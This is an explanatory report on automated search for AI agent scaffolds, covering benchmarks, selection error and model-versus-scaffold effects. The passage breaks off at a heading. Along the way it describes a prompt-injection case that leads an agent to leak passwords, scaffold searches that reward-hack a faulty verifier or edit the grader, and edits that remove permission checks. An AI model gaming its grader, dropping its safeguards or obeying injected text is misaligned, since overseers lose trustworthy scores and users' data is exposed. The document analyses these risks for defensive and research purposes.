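# Automated Scaffold Search: Does It Amplify AI Agents' Capability More Than Their Risk?

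## Models, scaffolds and the question in dispute

An AI agent is a language model combined with a scaffold, a program that lets the model open files, run commands and browse the web over many steps, feeding the results of each step into the next. Developers can improve an agent by training a better model or by building a better scaffold. In recent years they have also automated the second approach through scaffold search, in which a program proposes scaffolds, scores them on tasks and builds on the results while the model stays unchanged. Scaffold search needs no training run, so anyone with access to a capable model can try it. Researchers disagree about how much it adds to what agents can do, and about whether it adds danger faster than usefulness.

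### One bug, with and without a scaffold

An example of a small task is fixing a fault in a website's login code that lets a visitor in when the password field is empty. Someone has reported the fault in the project's repository, which stores the program's source files. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, uses nearly the same example.

A language model on its own turns text into more text, and how it does so depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, describes the bare model as having no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. Given only the bug report, it will write a plausible patch for code it has not seen. It helps if a person pastes in the login file, but if the fault is in a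 second file that the first one depends on, the model cannot open that file. It also cannot run the project's tests, so a patch with a typing error is a failed attempt.

The same model can also be run inside a program. Before the first call, the program assembles a prompt from the bug report, some standing instructions and a description of three tools: read a file, edit a file, run the tests. The model's reply is a request, in a fixed format, to read the login file. The program adds the file's contents to the prompt and calls the model again. The next reply is a request for the second file, and the one after that contains an edit, which the program makes on disk. The model then requests a test run. One test fails, the program adds the error message to the next prompt, and the model replies with a corrected edit. This time the tests pass, the model returns no further tool request, and the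 program stops.

The weights were identical in both attempts. Latent.Space's *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026), an issue of a newsletter for AI engineers, summarizes the loop in two lines. While the model returns tool calls, the program executes the tool, captures the result, adds it to the context and calls the model again. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, credit an earlier method, ReAct, with formalizing this cycle of reasoning and action. The model has access to earlier results only because the program puts them back into the prompt, so the scaffold provides any memory this agent has of its own work.

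The model in the middle is the backbone model. The scaffold is everything else in the agent, including its prompts, tools, memory and control flow. Gertler and colleagues sort it into eight components, including the sandbox that limits which files and networks the agent's commands can reach, and the permission rules that make the agent ask before it acts. Much of an agent's safeguards are therefore part of the scaffold, and a new scaffold can loosen them. The scaffold excludes the model's weights, the training data and the environment that the agent works on (here, the repository). The boundary is slightly blurred because developers do some of a model's later training inside particular scaffolds, which adapts the weights to them.

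Many sources say "harness" where others say "scaffold", and this report uses the two words interchangeably. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything except the model and dates the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026. Some sources distinguish the words, including Hugging Face, which uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from, such as instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the code that calls the model and determines when to stop. Gertler and colleagues gave up the distinction because a running agent keeps rebuilding its own prompts and tool lists, which makes the two hard to separate in practice.

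### Changing the weights and changing the scaffold

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights, the numbers inside the model, and Σ is the scaffold. Training replaces θ by running the agent through many tasks, scoring the results and adjusting the weights. A scaffold-only change replaces Σ and keeps θ. For the login bug, such a change could add a fourth tool that searches every file for a phrase, or a rule that sends the model back to work if it stops before the tests pass.

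Both are edits to text or code, which a developer can quickly undo. As *Harness-Zero* (2026) points out, such work improves the agent's surroundings but not the model itself, so an agent without the improved scaffold loses the benefit. The distinction also matters for risk. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an agent that revises its own scaffold, and expects that self-improvement would be more dangerous if the system also updated its weights. The paper relies on people being able to watch what the system does, and considers this clearly insufficient for a system that also updates its weights.

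Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, by scaffolding or other means. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, that a better prompt helps a model use its existing capabilities but does not reliably supply knowledge the model lacks. A scaffold can go further, since it can fetch a missing file. If the model then fixes a bug, whether it could always do so is partly a matter of words, but the answer affects how we judge a safety tester who tried the bare model and saw it fail. If the scaffold only elicits, the tester tested badly. If the scaffold adds something, the tester was right about the model but would have been wrong to conclude the same about the agent.

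People built the early scaffolds by hand, and many still do. They read the records of failed runs, guess what went wrong, change a prompt or a tool, and run the tasks again. Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes both a manual and an automated case of this work. The team behind the coding agent Cline tuned its scaffold manually on Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks such as building an operating system kernel from source. A few months later, an agent ran the same method by itself for 17 hours, using about $50 of computing. The two cases used different backbone models, so they don't provide a direct comparison of manual and automated tuning. In a scaffold search, the model or agent that writes and revises the scaffolds is called the meta agent, and methods differ in how they choose what it tries next. People still choose the tasks and the scoring rule, and the search optimizes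 for whatever scores well under that rule.

### How researchers keep score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading attempts. Coding researchers widely use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from popular Python projects. An attempt passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before. The login patch, for example, has to reject an empty password and still accept the right one. Anthropic stresses that such a score measures the model and the scaffold together.

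The same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so scores have to be reported with the number of attempts allowed. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that an agent solves on its first attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a task independently succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@3 of 87.5%, with the same model and scaffold. Comparing one agent's pass@1 with another's pass@3 would be very little help in judging which is better.

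Gains can be reported in percentage points or relative to the starting score, and the two are easy to confuse. A rise from 40% to 50% is a gain of ten percentage points, or 25% relative to the starting score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports changes in percentage points. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025), a paper on searching for scaffolds with both capability and safety in mind, reports its headline gains relative to the starting score, which produces much larger figures when that score is low.

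A benchmark is also a sample of the tasks it could have contained. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the measured score, computed by a method that would capture the true score in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. Its width depends mostly on the number of tasks. Rosser and Foerster use 250 tasks for their final measurements, which gives a score near 50% an interval of roughly six points either way. With 50 tasks, it would be about 14 points either way. Two scaffolds that finish five points apart on 250 tasks may well be equally good.

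Search makes this problem worse, because it tries many scaffolds and keeps the one that scored best. Suppose a search produces 200 scaffolds, and each has a 50% chance of solving each of 250 tasks. The best one will still score around 59%, purely by luck. The standard remedy is to test the winner on tasks that the search didn't use. Rosser and Foerster report their results on such held-out tasks. HarnessOpt-Bench, a benchmark that Schmid describes, is stricter. An agent edits its scaffold using feedback from one set of tasks, and a separate system then tests the result on hidden ones. Held-out tasks from the same benchmark remove the advantage of lucky selection from the score, but they can't show that the scaffold would help with a different kind of work.

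### Three positions

Some writers see scaffolding as a cheap and powerful way to make agents stronger, which is encouraging or alarming depending on who uses it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) argued this early, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques that developers apply after a model's main training, and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement as each. They concluded that the benefits were significant and the costs usually small. They added that this matters for governance, because few organizations can afford to train a leading model but many more people can enhance one, perhaps in ways its developer did not anticipate. Only part of their evidence concerns scaffolds. Scaffolding was one of their five types of technique, and prompting, another of the five, also counts as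 scaffold in the broad sense, but several of the others involve further training and so change the weights. Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* goes further and claims that a decent model in a great harness beats a great model in a bad one, based on personal experience of building such systems.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks the model matters more than the scaffold. In an interview that Latent.Space quotes, Brown says that before companies trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, engineers built elaborate systems that called an older model many times to approximate reasoning. Reasoning models then did the same from a single plain question, and the extra machinery became unnecessary and in many ways made results worse. Brown expects more capable models to replace much of today's scaffolding too. This is a strong argument about scaffolds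 that make up for weak reasoning, but a weaker one about scaffolds that open files and run tests, since a model can't work out the contents of a file it never receives by reasoning alone. Latent.Space also fairly warns that people on both sides of the debate tend to sell what they praise, whether harnesses or models.

Another, more worried view is that scaffolding mainly exposes weaknesses the model already has. Rosser and Foerster come closest to this view. They warn that someone who adds a scaffold to improve performance may "unknowingly expose weaknesses in the base LLM" (the backbone model). A latent weakness is a flaw that is in the model all along but visible only under some scaffolds. In slides on the same work, however, they hypothesize that placing a model in a scaffold of several cooperating agents can also produce new behaviors and new openings for attack.

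These positions can all be partly true. Latent.Space likens the dispute over models and harnesses to an old one in finance, about how much of a trader's profit comes from skill and how much from the seat at a good bank. Fixing the login bug takes both a model that can spot the error and a scaffold that can open the file. Removing either one cuts the success rate to nearly zero, so the credit can't be divided cleanly between them. An experimenter can measure the effect of changing one while the other stays fixed, but that effect may differ from one model to the next. Davidson could be right that a scaffold improves performance cheaply this year, and Brown could also be right that next year's model will make it redundant. The AI researcher Lilian Weng has suggested that models will absorb many of the improvements but people will still have to specify goals and supply context.

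The worry about weaknesses concerns safety, so it could hold whichever side is right about capability. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) divides threats into those that pass from the model into the agent unchanged, those that start in the model but become more effective because of the scaffold, and those that exist only because there is a scaffold. If a stranger adds a line to the bug report telling the reader to copy the site's passwords to a public page, a model without tools that goes along with this only produces text. The same model with a tool for running commands publishes the passwords, so the scaffold has amplified a weakness that the model already had. Gertler and colleagues mention an attack that belongs in the last group, in which a tool changes after passing inspection but is still trusted. A model without tools can't be attacked this way. One added tool could therefore raise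 an agent's score on bug fixes, expose an old flaw and create a new one. To say that the risk grew faster than the capability, one would need some way to compare the harm of leaked passwords with the benefit of repaired bugs.

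## How a program searches for better scaffolds

A program that searches for scaffolds usually scores each one only by the share of tasks it solves, such as repairing bugs, and doesn't count harms such as leaked passwords. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) splits any such search into three parts, which describe the methods of 2026 equally well.

The search space is the set of scaffolds that the program can write. Some early methods could change only the wording of a prompt, so they could not find a scaffold with an extra tool or a different order of steps. Hu and colleagues wrote each scaffold as Python code. Python can express any computation, so in principle this space contains every possible scaffold. Language models are also good at writing code, and people can read the result.

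The search algorithm chooses which scaffold to try next. It has to divide its effort between refining the best scaffold so far and trying different ones, because refining alone can get stuck on a design that no small change improves. The evaluation function scores each candidate. That score could include cost, speed or safety, and Rosser and Foerster's AgentBreeder includes safety.

### The objective

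Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, express the goal as a formula:

H* = arg max over H of E[ r(τ, x) ], with x ~ X and τ ~ p_M(H, x)

Here M is the backbone model, H is a scaffold, and x is a task drawn from X, the tasks the agent is meant to do. Running M inside H on task x produces τ, the full record of the run. The function r scores that record, for example 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. E is the average score over tasks and over the randomness in the model's replies, and H* is the scaffold with the highest average. Since M is fixed, H* is the best scaffold only for that model, and a different model may have a different one.

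*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) adds two constraints. The average number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) has to stay within a limit. A new scaffold also has to pass a gate, which checks that the changed code runs and that the scaffold does no worse than the starting one on a set of validation tasks.

A search can't test an agent on every task it might meet, so it estimates average performance from a sample. In a typical protocol, such as the one in *HarnessFlow* (2026), the search gets a fixed number of attempts, scores the candidates on validation tasks, picks the highest scorer and reports its result on held-out tasks. The search may never write a good scaffold, or it may write one and pick another by mistake. *VERSE* (2026) defines selection error as the expected gap in performance between the chosen scaffold and the best one in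 the pool. Reusing the same tasks every round makes this error worse because, as *RRSI* (2026) warns, fitting to those tasks can look like improvement.

Scoring also takes a lot of compute, because most methods run every candidate on every validation task. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) selects validation tasks adaptively. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it matched full scoring with 20% of the evaluations.

### Meta Agent Search

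Hu and colleagues demonstrated their idea with an algorithm called Meta Agent Search. GPT-4, the meta agent, wrote scaffolds that used the cheaper GPT-3.5 as their backbone model. Both models are long out of date, but later methods kept much of the algorithm's loop.

The search begins with an archive of scaffolds and their scores. The researchers seeded it with well-known handmade designs. One prompts the model to reason step by step before answering, another has it criticize and revise its own answer, and a third has several copies of the model debate. The researchers also supplied a framework of under 100 lines that handled basic jobs such as calling the model, so the meta agent only had to write one function that takes a task and returns an answer.

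In each round, the meta agent reads the archive, describes a new design in words and then writes it as code. It reviews its own draft twice, mainly to check that the design is new. The program runs the new scaffold on the validation questions, and if the code crashes, the meta agent tries to fix it, up to five times. The scaffold and its score then go into the archive. A search lasted 25 or 30 rounds and cost about $300 to $500, mostly for running the new scaffolds.

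The archive keeps weak scaffolds as well as strong ones, because later designs can borrow parts from them. In the search on ARC, a set of grid puzzles that each follow a hidden rule, the best scaffold combined ideas about feedback that first appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12. This scaffold has the model write five candidate programs for the rule and runs them on the puzzle's examples. It then collects comments from the model in roles such as "Efficiency Expert", revises each program up to three times and combines the best three. It solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-made design, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

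One line in the winning scaffold's code is meant to remove repetition from the feedback, but it splits the feedback into separate words and loses their order. The model was therefore revising its programs using jumbled feedback, and the scaffold still won. A search keeps whatever scores well, so the meta agent's explanation of a design may have little to do with why it works. The scaffold can also call the model 41 times on one puzzle, while plain step-by-step reasoning calls it once, so some of the gain may come from extra computation rather than better design.

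Hu and colleagues ran separate searches on four sets of questions and repeated them with an empty archive. The reading comprehension score is F1, which measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct answer. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Best hand-made design | Search from seeded archive | Search from empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
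| Grade-school math in several languages | 39.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| Mixed school and college subjects | 65.9 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The gains in reading and math are far larger than the margins of error, but the gains in the last two rows are not, since each score there has an interval of about three points either way. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge for the harder questions, which no arrangement of calls could supply. Their math scaffolds also did well on other math tests. The best solved 69.5% of GSM8K, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-made design.

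In math, the search surprisingly did much better when it started from an empty archive than when it was seeded with human designs. Hu and colleagues guess that the seeds had narrowed the search and that starting from nothing led to more varied designs. The result could also be luck, since the published intervals cover uncertainty about a finished scaffold's test score, not variation between runs of the search. In the other three domains, the seeds helped or at least did no harm.

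Each of these tasks was a single question with a single answer, unlike the work of an agent that spends an hour in someone's repository. The meta agent also received very little information from each trial. It received a scaffold's score, such as 40%, but not which questions the scaffold got wrong or why. Hu and colleagues listed detailed running logs as a promising addition.

### Giving the meta agent the whole record

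Meta-Harness, which Lee and colleagues released in March 2026, uses a full coding agent as its meta agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. Each scaffold the search tries gets a folder containing its source code, scores and traces, which are step-by-step logs of prompts, tool calls and results. The meta agent looks through these folders with ordinary command-line tools, decides what went wrong and writes new scaffolds. A separate program checks that each new scaffold loads properly, scores it and saves the results in a new folder. A typical run evaluates about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

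The folders let the meta agent choose what to read, since one evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of logs, far more than a model can read at once. In a search on Terminal-Bench 2, it read a median of 82 files per round, split about evenly between old code and traces. Earlier optimizers had worked from between 100 and 30,000 tokens per step. Lee and colleagues deliberately let the meta agent choose which earlier scaffold to build on, so that the search would improve as coding agents do. They think the method became practical only with the coding agents of early 2026, which means that scaffold search depends partly on better models.

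To find out which information mattered, they ran three versions of the search on text classification tasks, such as predicting a criminal charge from a case description. With only code and scores, the median candidate reached 34.6% accuracy. Adding model-written summaries raised this only to 34.9%. With the raw traces, the median was 50.0%, higher than the best candidate from either of the other versions. This is good evidence that the traces help, at least in this domain. The meta agent can use a trace to find the line of code responsible for a low score, which the score alone doesn't identify.

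In the logged search on Terminal-Bench 2, for example, the starting scaffold, Terminus-KIRA, scored 64.4%. The first two candidates each fixed a plausible bug and rewrote the prompt to tell the agent to clean up after itself. They scored 58.9% and 57.8%. In round three, the meta agent compared them and blamed the prompt change they shared, reasoning that the cleanup instruction led agents to delete files they still needed. It tried the bug fixes without the new prompt and got 63.3%. Three more changes to the prompt or the control flow also lowered the score.

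In round seven, the program left the existing parts of the scaffold unchanged and added one command that runs before the first model call. The command lists the available files, programming languages and installation tools, and the scaffold puts this list in the opening prompt. Without the list, agents usually spent their first two to four turns finding out the same things. This version became the best candidate of the run so far. The program's reasoning looks much like a competent engineer's. But with 89 tasks, some of these score changes must be noise, including the drop from 64.4% to 63.3%, which is a difference of about one task.

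The final results are uneven. In text classification, the chosen scaffold averaged 48.6% on test questions from three datasets, against 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-designed method. It also used less than a quarter as much context. The scaffold lists all the possible labels, shows one relevant example of each, and pairs similar examples that have different labels. Most of the gain came from the criminal charges dataset, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%, while on a chemistry dataset the scaffold did slightly worse than ACE. On nine other datasets not used in the search, it averaged 73.1%, against 70.2% for ACE.

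For olympiad-level math, the search produced a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems. The scaffold raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which the search had never used. But a standard keyword lookup produces most of that gain, and the scaffold beats it by only 1.3 points.

On Terminal-Bench 2, the searched scaffold scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 37.6%, against 35.5% for the next-best agent. These are the weakest of the results because Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, which they argued were too few to divide, and because the 1.7-point lead with Opus 4.6 amounts to about one and a half tasks. They checked the code for answers copied from particular tasks, but that wouldn't catch a scaffold that scored highest of many by luck. The scaffold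 with Opus 4.6 also finished behind ForgeCode, a hand-built agent listed at 81.8%, though Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce that score from ForgeCode's public code.

### A model that edits its own scaffold

Meta-Harness relies on a strong coding agent, even when the scaffold is for a much weaker model. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) instead uses the backbone model itself as the meta agent. The paper tests this method with three models from Chinese developers: MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5.

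Each round has three stages. In weakness mining, the agent attempts a set of tasks, and the system groups the failures by what the grader rejected, how the agent's behavior contributed, and the general habit behind that behavior. Two timeouts can therefore fall into different groups if one agent was stuck in a loop and the other was waiting for a huge download. In harness proposal, the model reads a summary of the largest and most fixable groups and writes several different edits to the harness. Each edit must be small, target one group, and include a note on what it might break. In proposal validation, the system tests each edit on the tasks that produced the failures and on a second set of tasks whose traces the model never sees.

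The system keeps an edit only if it raises the number of passes on at least one set without lowering it on the other. It then merges these edits into the scaffold and starts the next round.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a minimal scaffold, which had a short prompt and tools for reading, writing and editing files and running commands. It also had slots for helper agents, stored skills and a limit on tool use, but these were empty or switched off. Scores on the second set of tasks rose for every model on all three benchmarks. The third benchmark, AppWorld, involves jobs across several apps, such as requesting payments.

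| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

The model doesn't see the tasks that Zhang and colleagues call held-out, but scores on those tasks help decide which edits are kept, so any luck on them has already helped raise the final scaffold's score. An edit that has no effect has a slightly better than even chance of not lowering the score on each set, so more than a quarter of such edits would pass. The Terminal-Bench results also fit a small sample of 21 tasks attempted twice each, which would mean GLM-5 improved from 18 passes to 24. Its gain on SWE-bench Verified fits a single extra pass. Nine improvements out of nine are weaker evidence than they seem, because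 the acceptance rule rejects any edit that appears to make the scaffold worse.

Some of the gains are too large to be luck, such as GLM-5's on AppWorld. The final scaffold for that test included instructions to read every page of a list before changing anything, and to return an answer only when the task asked for one. The first instruction would help a real user whose transactions fill two pages. The second helps partly because it matches how the benchmark grades answers.

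Self-Harness's bare starting scaffold matters just as much when interpreting these gains. On Terminal-Bench, the retained edits added instructions for MiniMax M2.5 to create the required output file early and to change course after 50 tool messages, and for Qwen3.5 not to repeat a failed command exactly. An experienced engineer might well have included such rules from the start. Meta-Harness started from a strong hand-built scaffold on the full version of the same benchmark, and gained about two points with Opus 4.6 and four with Haiku 4.5. The models and tasks differ, so the two studies' gains aren't directly comparable, but much of Self-Harness's gain probably comes from catching up with ordinary good practice. That is still useful to anyone who has a new model but no engineer available to write a scaffold for it.

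### One round by hand

One of Qwen3.5's failures shows what happens to a single edit. The task, from Terminal-Bench 2.0, calls for a script named extract.js that pulls data out of a compiled program. The agent wrote the script, found that it needed changes, and tried to overwrite it, but the file tool returned an error. After several more edits to the file also failed, the agent deleted the script and stopped. The grader failed the run because extract.js was missing.

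Before changing the scaffold, it makes sense to check whether it caused the failure. Shah and Kathrotia suggest blaming the scaffold if the model had the right idea, or solved the task on another try, but a tool rejected its edit or the run ended before any tests. If every tool worked and every attempt failed on the substance of the problem, the model probably lacks the ability, and the search should not try to fix that failure. They also warn against drawing conclusions from one run, which may have failed because of a random slip. In this case the scaffold was probably at fault, because the model had produced a script and then lost it while struggling with the file tool, and other runs had also ended with required files missing.

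One edit that Qwen3.5 proposed makes the scaffold add a message to the prompt after a tool error. The message tells the model that a file is missing and that it must create the file immediately instead of exploring further. With the edited scaffold, the agent ran into problems again, but it then rebuilt the script, corrected its logic, ran it and checked the output, and the file was there when the grader looked for it.

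So far this shows only that the agent can now do one task. The message appears after any tool error, including errors unrelated to missing files, so it could easily mislead the model on other tasks. The system therefore reruns all the tasks. Qwen3.5's starting scores are consistent with 13 passes in 86 attempts on the first set and 10 in 42 on the second. Suppose that with the new message it passed 19 and 10. The system would keep the edit because the first count rose and the second didn't fall. If the model had passed 25 and 9, the system would have rejected the edit, even though the total rose by 11. The rule is strict because the second set represents all the work not used in the search, and a loss there may mean that the edit helps only with the tasks that prompted it.

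### Why the grader has to be right

In that round, the verifier, the check that reported the missing file, determined which runs counted as failures and therefore what the model tried to fix. Its counts also decided whether the edit stayed. If a verifier wrongly fails good work, the search tries to fix things that aren't broken. Wrongly passing bad work is more dangerous, because the search will find scaffolds that exploit the error.

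Suppose a scaffold actually solves a share s of its tasks, and the verifier wrongly passes a share f of the rest. Its measured score is then s + f(1 − s). Scaffold A solves 50% of tasks and the verifier passes none of its failures, so it scores 50%. Scaffold B solves 45%, but the verifier passes a fifth of its failures, so it scores 56% and the search picks B. For the login bug, this could happen if the tests checked that the site rejects an empty password but not that it accepts the right one. A patch that locks everybody out would pass. A person writing one patch might never think of that, but a search that tries hundreds of scaffolds has many chances to find one that produces such patches, and it then keeps that scaffold and builds on it. This is reward hacking, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Running more tasks doesn't help, because it makes the measured score more precise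 without correcting the verifier's errors.

The search must also be unable to change the verifier that scores each scaffold. A scaffold often contains its own checks, such as a rule that runs the tests before the agent stops, but the search can rewrite those, so the verifier must be separate. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, so that the meta agent can't raise a score by editing the grader or inventing results. *Meta-RTL* (2026), a search for scaffolds that improve chip designs, follows this approach with a sealed evaluator that neither the meta agent nor the scaffold can alter. The evaluator confirms that each altered circuit still behaves like the original. This separation is harder to maintain in systems that also edit their own optimizer, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

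These requirements help explain why the search methods concentrate on code, math and questions with known answers. Hu and colleagues noted in 2024 that many tasks have no agreed right answer, and that searching on them would need new kinds of evaluation. Even a good verifier can fail to measure something important. If an edit removed the rule that makes an agent ask before running a risky command, the agent might well finish more tasks, and Self-Harness's acceptance rule would count only the extra passes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that higher-stakes changes would need stronger checks than requiring that the pass rate not fall.

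## How much of an agent's performance comes from the scaffold and how much from the model

Scaffold search can add much capability only if scaffolds make a large difference to what an agent can do. Published estimates of that difference range from undetectable to sixfold. The experiments conflict less than they appear to, because they varied different things and started from very different baselines.

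### Splitting a score

Suppose a researcher runs two models in two scaffolds on the same tasks and gets these invented scores, in percent of tasks solved.

| | Plain scaffold | Better scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 40 | 55 |
| Strong model | 60 | 65 |

Switching to the strong model adds 20 points in the plain scaffold and 10 in the better one. The average of the two, 15 points, is the model effect. Switching to the better scaffold adds 15 points for the weak model and 5 for the strong one, so the scaffold effect is 10 points. The interaction is the change in the scaffold's benefit when the strong model replaces the weak one, here 5 − 15 = −10 points. It is negative because the two improvements overlap. For instance, the better scaffold might catch careless edits that the strong model rarely makes. Without overlap, the strong model in the better scaffold would have scored 75.

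Because the scaffold and the model interact this strongly, the share of performance credited to the scaffold depends on which one a team changes first. Moving from the weakest combination to the strongest gains 25 points. If the team changes the scaffold first, the scaffold seems to add 15 points and the model 10. If it changes the model first, the model seems to add 20 points and the scaffold 5. Both accounts are correct, and the average scaffold effect of 10 points is wrong for both models.

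For larger grids, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write each score as a sum:

y = μ + α + β + γ + ε

The score of one model in one scaffold on one run is y, and μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect α, the scaffold effect β and the interaction γ are each a difference from what the preceding terms predict, and ε is the run's deviation from the average for that pair. Each effect's share of the total variation is the sum of its squares over all the scores, divided by the total of those sums for α, β, γ and ε. In the invented table, the model accounts for 64%, the scaffold for 29% and the interaction for 7%. These shares depend heavily on which models the researcher picked, because the effects are squared. If the two models were twice as far apart on average, the sum for α would be four times as large.

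An interaction between scaffold and model can also reverse a ranking. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four general scaffolds on three benchmarks, along with the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. These are some of its results for the scaffold OpenHands and a leaner one, PI, on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

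| | OpenHands | PI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 60.3 |

Claude scores 27 points lower in PI than in OpenHands, while GPT scores 11 points higher. The average change, a loss of 8 points, describes neither model. Claude's lead in OpenHands is only five tasks, each run once, and could be luck. Luck is a much harder way to explain the 38-point shift in the gap between Claude and GPT from one scaffold to the other, even though this is the most extreme contrast between the two models in the grid.

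Li and colleagues read the logs to see why some models and scaffolds worked badly together. PI puts no default time limit on commands, and 34 PI runs on two of the benchmarks got stuck on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most commands, so it needed less help from the scaffold. OpenHands stops a run after the same action fails several times. This ended 55 runs, 48 of them with the model Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit request without the text to insert. In one task, Kimi had worked out a design that passed in two other scaffolds, but OpenHands stopped it before it had written any code.

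### Evidence for large scaffold effects

The best-known comparison is *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), which collected 350 real bug reports in eight programming languages and gave every agent the same task prompt, one-hour limit and grader. Nine models in one scaffold, OpenClaw, solved between 48.6% and 78.0% of the tasks, a range of 29.4 percentage points. Five scaffolds running one model, Qwen 3.6-flash, solved between 38.6% and 66.0%, a range of 27.4 points.

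Zheng and colleagues tried two models in all five scaffolds, and scores varied by 27.4 points for the weaker model, Qwen, and by 12.5 points for the stronger one, GLM 5.1. Other papers, such as *Doc2Harness* (2026), compare the 27.4-point range with the range across models, which makes the scaffold seem to matter almost as much as the model. Each range also depends entirely on its highest and lowest scores. Dropping the weakest of the nine models shrinks the model range to 16.6 points, and dropping Qwen's worst scaffold shrinks the scaffold range to 18.6.

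Four scores from the same study make a real counterpart to the invented table.

| | GenericAgent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 38.6 | 66.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 63.1 | 73.4 |

The scaffold effect is about 19 points, the model effect 16 and the interaction −17. Qwen in the good scaffold beats GLM in the bad one by 231 tasks to 221, which fits Osmani's claim that a great harness can make up for a lesser model. But these two scaffolds are Qwen's best and worst. In the three best scaffolds, GLM leads Qwen by 7 to 12 points, and the differences between scaffolds are smaller than that.

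Zheng and colleagues also report a much bigger effect, with the same model, GLM 5.1, scoring 19.1% in one version of the scaffold and 73.4% in another. In the low-scoring version, the model had to write its changes as a patch, which requires exact line numbers and context, and the grader could not apply 69% of the patches. In the other version, the model edited the files and the program exported the patch. The result shows that a crude scaffold can make a model score far below its ability, but it is weak evidence of how much a good scaffold improves on an ordinary one that already works.

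*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects more public results showing large gaps between scaffolds running the same model. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 68% in SWE-agent, a scaffold built for fixing bugs, and at 34% in a generalist scaffold. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the gap is nearly 48 points. Some of the paper's other examples use figures from companies that sell the better scaffold, so those deserve less weight.

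Scaffolds can produce similar gaps on specialized tasks, even when all of them work. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark of biological data analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a simple scaffold, 48.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 61.7% in the Latch agent. Replacing Opus with the smaller Sonnet model in Claude Code lowered the score by only three points.

#### Different scaffolds, different solved tasks

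Total scores can also hide what a scaffold changes, because two scaffolds with similar scores may solve different tasks. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source agents, all using GPT-4o, on the 300 bug reports of SWE-bench Lite. The best agent solved 147. Together the five solved 184, so GPT-4o fixed 37 bugs in other scaffolds that it didn't fix in the best one. Only 52 bugs were solved by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like a limit of the model is a limit of the scaffold, and they use this to argue for scaffold search.

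Five agents also get five attempts, which could raise this count even if their scaffolds were identical. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of one scaffold with GPT-4 on the same benchmark. Each run solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the bugs, but with five attempts the figure was 31.3%, about 13 points above the average run. The five scaffolds in *ReCreate* together gained 12 points over the best of them. The comparison is rough because the models and starting scores differ, but luck between attempts could account for most or all of the 37 bugs. Showing that the scaffolds matter would require running the best scaffold five times and checking whether five different scaffolds still solve more.

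Comparing scaffolds task by task shows their effect more clearly than the union does. Li and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored 5.6 points higher in a scaffold called openJiuwen than in PI on TUA-Bench, a set of 120 general terminal tasks. It did better in openJiuwen on 22 tasks, worse on 13 and equally well on 85. The net gain was modest, but results differed on 35 tasks, with some of the differences again due to chance.

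#### The sixfold claim

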